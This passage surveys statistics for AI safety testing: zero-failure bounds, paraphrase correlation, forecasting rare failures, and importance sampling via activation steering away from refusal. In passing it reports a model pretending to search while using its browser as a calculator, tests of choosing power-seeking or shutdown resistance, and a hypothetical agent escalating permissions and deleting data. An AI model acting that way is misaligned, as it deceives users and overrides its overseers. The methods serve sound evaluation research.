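For θ = 0.1%, n is 2,995, so passing 2,995 independent tests without a failure supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass all of these tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate is at most 0.1%, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

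| Claimed upper limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures the limit allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10,000 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 0.1% claim from 2,995 to about 4,700.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to published safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, can support a limit on the compliance rate no lower than 0.57%. A model that complied with 0.1% of such requests would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

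The formula is much older than language models. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of 45 passed tests, which support 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most 5%. Hamlet thought 45 tests far too few, and objected that the number depends on neither the size of the program nor the size of the input domain. But it shouldn't depend on either, because only the probability of drawing a failure matters. Three thousand random tests support the same claim for a billion triangles as for 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts.

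Hamlet also argued that good behaviour in one part of a complex program predicts nothing about another part. The claim about the overall failure rate still holds, but the rate for a particular user may be different. An overall rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 answers, or that one prompt in 1,000 fails every time. A tester who samples one answer per prompt can't tell which.

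Even if the limit is low, a model may still be likely to fail at least once over a long series of uses. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherloua, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model's reliability is 99.9% for one task but 37% for 1,000 independent tasks.

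### Why ten paraphrases are not ten tests

A tester who needs 3,000 prompts might write 300 and have a language model produce nine paraphrases of each. But the formula assumes independent draws, and different wordings of the same prompt tend to give the same result, as they did in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. So if a prompt has already passed, a pass on its paraphrase adds little information.

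The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how closely results agree across paraphrases of the same original prompt, or seed. It is the share of the total variance in results that lies between seeds. If ρ is 0, two wordings of one seed agree no more often than two unrelated prompts. If ρ is 1, all wordings of a seed get the same result, as in a homogeneous class, so testing a second wording adds no information.

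Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The average result for m wordings of one seed then has variance

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For independent tests it would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) is called for short, traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective number of independent tests. With 100 seeds, 10 wordings of each and a correlation of 0.5, this is

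1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1,000 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 182.

Writing 100 wordings per seed instead of 10 raises the effective number only to 198. It cannot exceed 200, because all the wordings of one seed together count as at most 1/ρ independent tests.

Correlations this high occur. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.8 and 1.1 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was lower, at 0.258, but the 2,400 answers were still equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

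The results for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the labels for two paraphrases of the same question. Two paraphrases got different labels 14% of the time, whereas two unrelated questions would differ about 47% of the time, and 1 − 14/47 ≈ 0.7. At that correlation, ten wordings of one question provide about as much information as 1.4 independent tests.

Refusals may behave differently. The 19 failures that Moshood and colleagues confirmed came from only 11 of 167 requests. The correlation among rewordings of the same request was between about 0.04 and 0.2, depending on how the failures were divided among the 11 requests. The roughly 20 rewordings of each request therefore gave about as much information as 4 to 11 independent tests. The true correlation is probably higher, because the count excludes requests that the model failed to refuse in their original wording.

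Kaur warns that the design effect describes variance, so inserting the effective number, 182, into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough limit. If all 1,000 tests pass, treating them as independent gives a limit of 0.3%, and treating them as 182 tests gives 1.6%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary from seed to seed following a beta distribution, gives about 1.0% for the same correlation. When no test fails, the results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation or to tell which limit is best.

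Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports harmful responses in 4 of 328 cases. Each case is one prompt, to which Anthropic sampled five responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is more relevant to users, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

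### Dividing a fixed budget

A tester who can afford 1,000 answers has to choose the number of seeds S, wordings per seed W, and repeated answers per wording R. The variance of the estimated failure rate is

A/S + B/(S × W) + C/(S × W × R),

where A is the variance between seeds, B the variance between wordings of one seed, and C the variance between repeated answers to one prompt. The table assumes a failure rate of 10%, with 50% of the variance between seeds, 30% between wordings and 20% between repeated answers.

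| Seeds | Wordings per seed | Answers per wording | Standard error | Worth this many independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.2 points | 182 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 points | 172 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 2.7 points | 122 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 points | 19 |

For a fixed number of answers, new seeds are the best choice because they reduce all three terms. New wordings reduce the last two terms, and repeated answers reduce only the last.

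But a new seed usually costs more than a paraphrase, because somebody has to write it and work out the right answer. If a seed costs k times as much as running and marking one answer, the best number of wordings per seed is

√[k × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ].

With ρ = 0.5, that is 10 wordings if k is 100 and 2 if k is 4. So a hundred seeds with ten paraphrases each can be a sensible test set, as long as the tester doesn't report it as 1,000 independent tests.

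Adding more seeds doesn't reduce errors that all the answers share. If every seed appears in the same template, that template may raise or lower the whole score, so it is better to vary the template too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find out how much of the variance comes from items, templates and repeated runs. A judge can also consistently favour one system, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls running more items "futile" for reducing that part of the error.

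Repeated answers are still useful when the tester wants to know about particular prompts, or to separate the effect of wording from chance.

### Classes as strata

Classes still help when the tester uses them only as strata, to decide how many prompts to draw from each part of the domain. Let wₕ be the share of use in stratum h, θₕ its failure rate and nₕ the number of independent tests in it. The overall failure rate is Σ wₕθₕ, as before, and the variance of its estimate is

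Σ wₕ² × θₕ(1 − θₕ) ÷ nₕ.

Suppose 5% of the questions a chatbot receives are about medicine doses, and it gets 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest wrong. Its overall failure rate is 1.475%. The table compares ways of dividing 1,000 tests.

| Method | Tests on other questions | Tests on doses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without strata | about 950 | about 50 | 0.38 points |
| In proportion to use | 950 | 50 | 0.36 points |
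| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 0.31 points |
| Neyman allocation | 770 | 230 | 0.28 points |

Testing in proportion to use helps a little because the number of dose questions no longer varies by chance. Neyman allocation makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to wₕ × √[θₕ(1 − θₕ)], so strata where results vary more get more tests. In this example it nearly halves the variance, so 1,000 tests give as precise an estimate as about 1,900 random ones. Yet the dose stratum is far from homogeneous, with a failure rate of 20%.

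Gains in practice may be smaller. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped prompts by how much another model's answers to them varied in meaning. Equal or proportional allocation had about 91% of the squared error of random sampling, and an approximation to Neyman allocation had 84%.

The tester also needs the failure rates to calculate the allocation, and a small pilot can be misleading. If the model fails on 0.5% of ordinary questions, a pilot of 20 would find no failures 90% of the time. A tester who concluded from this that results in the stratum never vary would give it no further tests, although it makes up 95% of use. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than giving every stratum the same number of tests.

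The zero-failure limit still holds when each stratum's share of the tests exactly matches its share of use, because tests allocated this way are no more likely than random ones to miss every failure. The limit can be wrong for other allocations. For example, if 1,000 tests are split equally between two strata and none fails, only 500 of them cover the ordinary questions that make up nearly all use.

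In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) concentrate their tests much more heavily. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. Their program starts by testing random versions, then repeatedly shifts its tests towards values that appeared in failures.

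The estimate corrects for this by weighting each failure by how often its prompt occurs in the original distribution, divided by how often the program draws it. Suppose 2/7 occurs in 5% of versions and the program uses it in half of the tests. A failure with 2/7 then counts as 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 failures, and a failure without it counts as 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer answers to get results as precise as those from uniform sampling. They found failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on the same problem.

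The method works well here because each problem has a few variables and software can compute every right answer. Kim and colleagues also report only cases with enough observed failures to learn from. Questions that users write freely don't come with a list of variables.

### Sampling the wording as well

A tester can treat templates as a sample too and estimate how the score varies across them. Running a whole benchmark under 100 templates takes 100 times as much compute as running it under one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs only some combinations of questions and templates and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. For instance, it can estimate the score that 95% of the templates reach. Its estimates apply to the pool of templates it was given, so they extend to users' wording only if the pool resembles that wording.

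An average for each template still doesn't show which questions fail. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) therefore estimates each question's success rate across many wordings. Its reliability curve plots the share of questions with a success rate of at least τ, for every level τ.

Suppose model A gets 80% of the questions right in every wording and the rest always wrong, while model B gets each question right in 80% of its wordings. Both average 80%. But at τ = 100%, the curve is at 80% for model A and at zero for model B, because model B gets no question right in every wording.

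The paper calls a question "reliable" if the model succeeds on every tested wording, and notes that untested wordings may still fail. If the model passes on ten randomly drawn wordings with sampling switched off, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 26%, at 95% confidence, on the share of all wordings it would fail.

Faulty scoring can distort these estimates, as it did the early ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models on five benchmarks with five prompt variants each. One variant on ARC-Challenge asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the scoring program read only the first character of the answer, which lowered the apparent accuracy by 72% to 88%. Fixing the scoring recovered nearly all of the loss.

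### Drawing prompts as users write them

All these calculations apply to actual use only if requests are as frequent in the test as in use and are worded realistically. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates how often a request occurs from how a given group of users phrases it. Studies of prompt sensitivity show that wording matters, but they don't measure how often users choose a wording that fails.

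Benchmarks seldom meet this condition. Kaur compared two benchmark sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. Even if a model passes every prompt in such a benchmark, the result puts no limit on its failure rate in use without an assumption that links the distribution of benchmark prompts to that of real ones.

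A model's test results can change with the distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used several language models to define artificial prompt distributions. The estimated probability of excessively long or repetitive answers varied considerably between distributions, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading these estimates as rates in actual use.

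A developer with access to past conversations can come much closer. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, among others, so the results best describe the remaining traffic.

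With about 700,000 conversations, they calculated they would detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.00286% of responses. The zero-failure formula would give a threshold of about 0.0004%. Theirs is higher because they assumed the audit was certain to notice a type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. A type at their threshold would occur 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a sample this large requires further assumptions.

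Williams and colleagues then compared their forecasts with the rates after release. Forecasts from recent conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, by a factor of 2.44. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall as the simulation, but the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed most.

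Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the real service. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the tested system differs from the one users will have.

### When users or topics change

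Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, and usage then shifts. If no prompt becomes more than c times as common, the new failure rate is at most c times the old one, because each term in Σ p(x) f(x) grows by a factor of at most c. If dose questions rise from 1% to 5% of use and nothing else becomes more common, the limit rises to 0.5%. The failure rate itself would rise fivefold only if all the failures were in dose questions.

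Entirely new kinds of prompt are a bigger problem. If they make up 2% of use and the other 98% is unchanged, the tester can only claim that the overall failure rate is at most about 2.1%, since every new prompt might fail. Rerunning the old tests wouldn't lower this figure.

Strata make some shifts easier to handle, because a tester who has measured each stratum separately can reweight the strata. According to Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherloua and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading questions. If nine questions in ten resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the overall failure rate is 12.7%. With those proportions reversed, it is 41.2%. Both figures depend on the failure rate within each set staying the same, and it may change if the new users also make more typing errors or write in another language.

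Zhao recommends stating in advance which changes require a new assessment. These include changes to the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, the filters around it and how it is used. A new judge or scoring rule can also change the measured failure rate, even if the service stays the same.

Attackers cause the most extreme shift. If an attacker finds a prompt with a failure probability of 90% and sends only that prompt, the model fails on 90% of that attacker's attempts, even if it passed 3,000 tests drawn from ordinary use.

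## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

A model can pass 3,000 random tests and still fail a million times in a billion uses. Running a billion tests before release is impractical, so researchers have tried to get more information from each test prompt by estimating its probability of failure instead of recording a single pass or failure. These estimates may make it possible to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of prompts.

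### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating the failure probability p of every test prompt, which they call its elicitation probability. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so no forecast can exceed 100%.

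Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among n prompts, the highest score should be close to the one that only a share 1/n of prompts exceed. Call that score Q. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives

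−log n = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a.

The paper prints −(log n − b) ÷ a, which has the wrong sign in front of b. Converting Q back into a probability gives the forecast, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Here is an invented example. A tester estimates the failure probabilities of 1,000 prompts. The highest is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the scores from first to tenth lie exactly on a line. One prompt in 1,000 then scores at least −2.22 and one in 100 scores at least −2.63, so a is about −5.68 and b about −19.52. For 100,000 prompts,

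Q = −(11.51 − 19.52) ÷ (−5.68) ≈ −1.41,

which corresponds to a failure probability of 1.7%. The formula with the wrong sign would give 99.6%.

| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1,000,000,000 | 45% | forecast |

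If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing any failure would have been about 0.02%. The line also puts the chance of at least one failure among 100,000 answers to 100,000 prompts at about 12%. Most of those failures would come from prompts that fail less than 2% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples. As a sample of random quantities grows, the distribution of its maximum approaches one of three standard distributions. A straight line fits one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by an analogy with how a language model's error falls during training, so the case for it depends mainly on how accurate the forecasts are.

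### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for hazardous information. They tested two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with the base models Anthropic developed them from. A small sample of the prompts served as the test set, and a larger sample stood in for actual use.

Estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of answers per prompt. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one short harmful answer for each request and multiplied the model's probabilities for each token in that answer. This takes a single calculation per prompt, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it underestimates the true probability of a harmful answer.

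When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test set, 72% were. They also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log p. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. The bell curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which contain little information about the worst ones.

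The next table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

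The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The average difference between forecast and true value was below two percentage points, so most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities.

Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst one in the test set gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about three. The forecasts predicted three times out of four when the highest failure probability would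 rise from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set.

The researchers also tested prompts that were not written to cause trouble. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or resist being shut down. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.06 powers of ten. But the probabilities of choosing these options were often high already, which leaves less room for a large error. A quiz answer also may not predict what a model does in a real task.

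### What the line can miss

The forecast uses differences in failure probability between prompts, so the method doesn't need homogeneous classes. If every prompt had the same failure probability, all the scores would be equal and there would be nothing to extrapolate. These differences are also why passing a test on one prompt is poor evidence that the model will pass on others.

The forecast still assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in their number, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecast also assumes the line continues beyond the last tested prompt. Suppose, in the invented example, that one prompt in 20,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts will miss the phrase 95% of the time, and the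 tester will then forecast a highest failure probability of 1.7% among 100,000 prompts, even though about five of them will contain the phrase and have a failure probability of 90%.

Such groups are plausible, since most of one model's failures on a juggling problem involved the fraction 2/7. The tester could not detect such a group from the ten highest scores, because those scores could still fit a line perfectly.

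With only ten scores, a change in one can also change the forecast a lot. If the highest failure probability in the example were 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the first and tenth scores would forecast 0.3% for 100,000 prompts instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so their forecasts don't have a confidence level like the 95% for the zero-failure limit. Their tests also stopped at about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but the last row of a table like the one above is hard to check.

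### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a common prompt causes it only once in many answers. Fitting a line through the highest scores is a way to forecast failures from rare prompts, but it requires each prompt's failure probability, which is hard to measure when the output is rare.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) showed how much testers can miss when they sample only one answer to a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, 10,000 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

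| Model | Harmful answer when sampling was off | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. The figure for Olmo suggests the judge raised false alarms less often than that. If false alarms were equally common for all five models, they could explain at most about 18 of the 74 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

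### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to measure a rare output. The tester makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, samples answers from the copy, and corrects for the alteration. If P(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and Q(y) is the probability that the copy does, the estimate is the average of

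P(y) ÷ Q(y) for a harmful answer, and 0 for a harmless one.

Kim and colleagues applied the same correction to prompts when they tested some numbers in a problem more often than others.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the altered copy gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy then gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the copy, the tester sees about 250 harmful answers, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would see no harmful answer 95% of the time.

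The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but it can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the original has two harmful answers, A with probability 0.00001 and B with probability 0.00009. The copy gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true value, 0.0001. In the other runs, B usually appears once and is weighted by 0.00009 ÷ 0.00001 = 9, so the estimate is about 0.018, 180 times the true value.

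Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and warn that the sampled answers can't rule it out. In the example, a tester who never sees B has 250 harmful answers with the same weight, so the estimate looks very reliable.

Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states while it writes. They shift the states away from the pattern associated with refusing, then blend the result with the original model so that the copy differs from it no more than necessary. With this copy they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, and it reduced the number of answers needed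 by more when those failures were rarer.

They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request and excluded requests where none of those answers was a failure. This check can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the 5 in a trillion they report for Phi-4 on one request.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in the tail

Because each estimate needs relatively few answers, Angell and colleagues could compare many wordings. They had Grok 3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

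Ordinary tests would rarely reveal such a difference. A tester who sampled 100 answers to the riskier wording would see only refusals 87% of the time, and would then conclude that the model handles both wordings alike. But the ratio between their failure probabilities is far too large for the two wordings to belong to one homogeneous class.

To confirm the effect, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and, for each one, sampled 100 answers to the original wording and to the wording with the highest estimate.

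| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

This compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it shows how widely wordings differ, not the effect of a typical rewording. Some rewordings also changed the request. One published example asks how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, but its rewording mentions only confronting him and avoiding detection. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent but don't report a systematic check like the one by Moshood and colleagues.

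They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ as

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

This method assumes no particular shape for the tail, but it can't predict anything worse than the worst tested prompt, because F(τ) is 1 for every higher τ. The test was also easier than making predictions for new requests, because individual rewordings were split at random, so nearly every request had some of its 25 rewordings in both groups.

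### Checking estimates of one in a billion

To test much rarer outputs, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate. In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in the text that a model writes. For each of many ordinary texts, they add up the probabilities that the model gives the token at each position until it first appears. The average of these sums is within a percent or two of the true probability, even if the token never appears in any of the texts. Measuring a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by counting appearances would take about 100 billion texts.

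Yang and colleagues make their altered copy by retraining the model's parameters. The training rewards a signal that tends to accompany the event, such as a higher probability for the chosen token, and penalises departures from the original model. The event stays rare if the penalty is too large, while too small a penalty results in a copy that learns only a few of the ways the event can happen, which makes the estimates far too low. The program therefore adjusts the penalty during training.

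For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the copy. On GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, the method used 128 samples per estimate. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of these estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. A factor of 16 is a wide margin, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

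The appearance of a token provides an obvious training signal, but it is not a safety failure. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. They suggest rewarding the delete command, which is a necessary step and is easier to measure than the whole sequence. If the signal favours only some of the ways to reach the failure, the penalty can't recover the others.

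Long outputs make the problem harder, because the weight P(y) ÷ Q(y) is a product with one factor per token. If the two models' probabilities differed by 10% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight would be off by a factor of about 117 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000. Yang and colleagues used models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and texts of up to 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that don't reason before answering. Agents that work for hours write far longer outputs than either group tested.

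### Sampling from the original model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a method that needs no altered copy. Their program writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It duplicates some of the unfinished answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail, drops some from the rest, and changes the answers' weights to compensate.

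For example, suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look suspicious. The program might continue with 50 copies of the two suspicious answers and 50 ordinary answers. The copies have a total weight of 0.02, the same as the two originals, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the copies end in a failure and no ordinary answer does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but leaves it correct on average.

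Liu and colleagues compared their method with activation steering and with twisted SMC (sequential Monte Carlo), an earlier method that trains an extra function to guide the model towards failures. Each method used 1,024 samples per run on Llama 3.1 8B, and the estimates below are averages over five runs. The reference values come from 10,000 ordinary answers. The last column, calculated from the reference values, shows the typical error of an estimate averaged over five runs of ordinary sampling.

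| Type of request | Reference | Twisted SMC | Steering | Liu and colleagues' method | Typical error, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% | 0.22 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% | 0.27 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 0.07 points |

Twisted SMC found no failures in the last row, where the model fails about once in 400 answers. The new method came closest to the reference in all three rows, but ordinary sampling with the same number of answers would probably have done at least as well. None of these failures is rare enough to need a special method.

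In another experiment, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best versions of the new method, which grouped unfinished stories first by the model's hidden states and later by a toxicity score, were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, perhaps because the first few words seldom show whether a story will become toxic. The one-in-80,000 rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it could easily be off by a quarter, and small differences between the methods mean little.

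Sampling from the original model has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common, and reused the old samples. Estimates from steering and twisted SMC were about 60% too low because those methods had concentrated their samples on the most toxic stories. Their own method, which samples from the original model, was off by 1% to 14%. A developer who broadens a safety policy would therefore need new samples for methods that use an altered copy of the model.

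### Choosing a method

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | When the result is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the highest scores | Rare prompts | Token probabilities for a chosen answer, or many sampled answers | The test set misses a dangerous kind of prompt, or harmful answers differ from the chosen one |
| Activation steering | Rare outputs to one prompt | The model's parameters and hidden states | The altered copy seldom gives some of the harmful answers |
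| Retraining a copy | Rare outputs to one prompt | The model's parameters and the means to train them | The training signal favours only some ways to fail |
| Copying unfinished answers | Rare outputs to one prompt | The ability to continue unfinished answers, and hidden states for the best results | No answer that leads to a failure appears in the sample |

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers could use the first method with repeated sampling, at considerable cost. The developer can use any of the four methods. All of them give results that are too low if the judge fails to recognise harmful answers.

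Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the failure probabilities that Jones and colleagues extrapolate. This would remove the need to choose one harmful answer in advance, but errors in the estimates would carry over into the forecast. If the estimator in the invented example underestimated every prompt's failure probability by a factor of ten, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

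## What can a safety case still claim from test results?

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use safety cases to justify putting a system into use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks for advanced AI.

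A common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, such as test results, and the argument is the rule that leads from those facts to the claim. The paper builds a template for AI safety cases from a review of 112 studies.

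Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

### Five hundred refusals

Suppose a safety case claims that a model declines requests of type T, such as requests for help with making explosives. The evidence is that the model declined 500 of them. To get from the evidence to the claim, the developer needs two premises:

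1. The one answer sampled for each tested prompt shows what the model always does with that prompt.
2. The model treats every untested request of type T as it treated the tested ones.

The second premise is the uniformity hypothesis, applied to all requests of type T as a single class. The claim follows from the two premises, but the safety case states neither.

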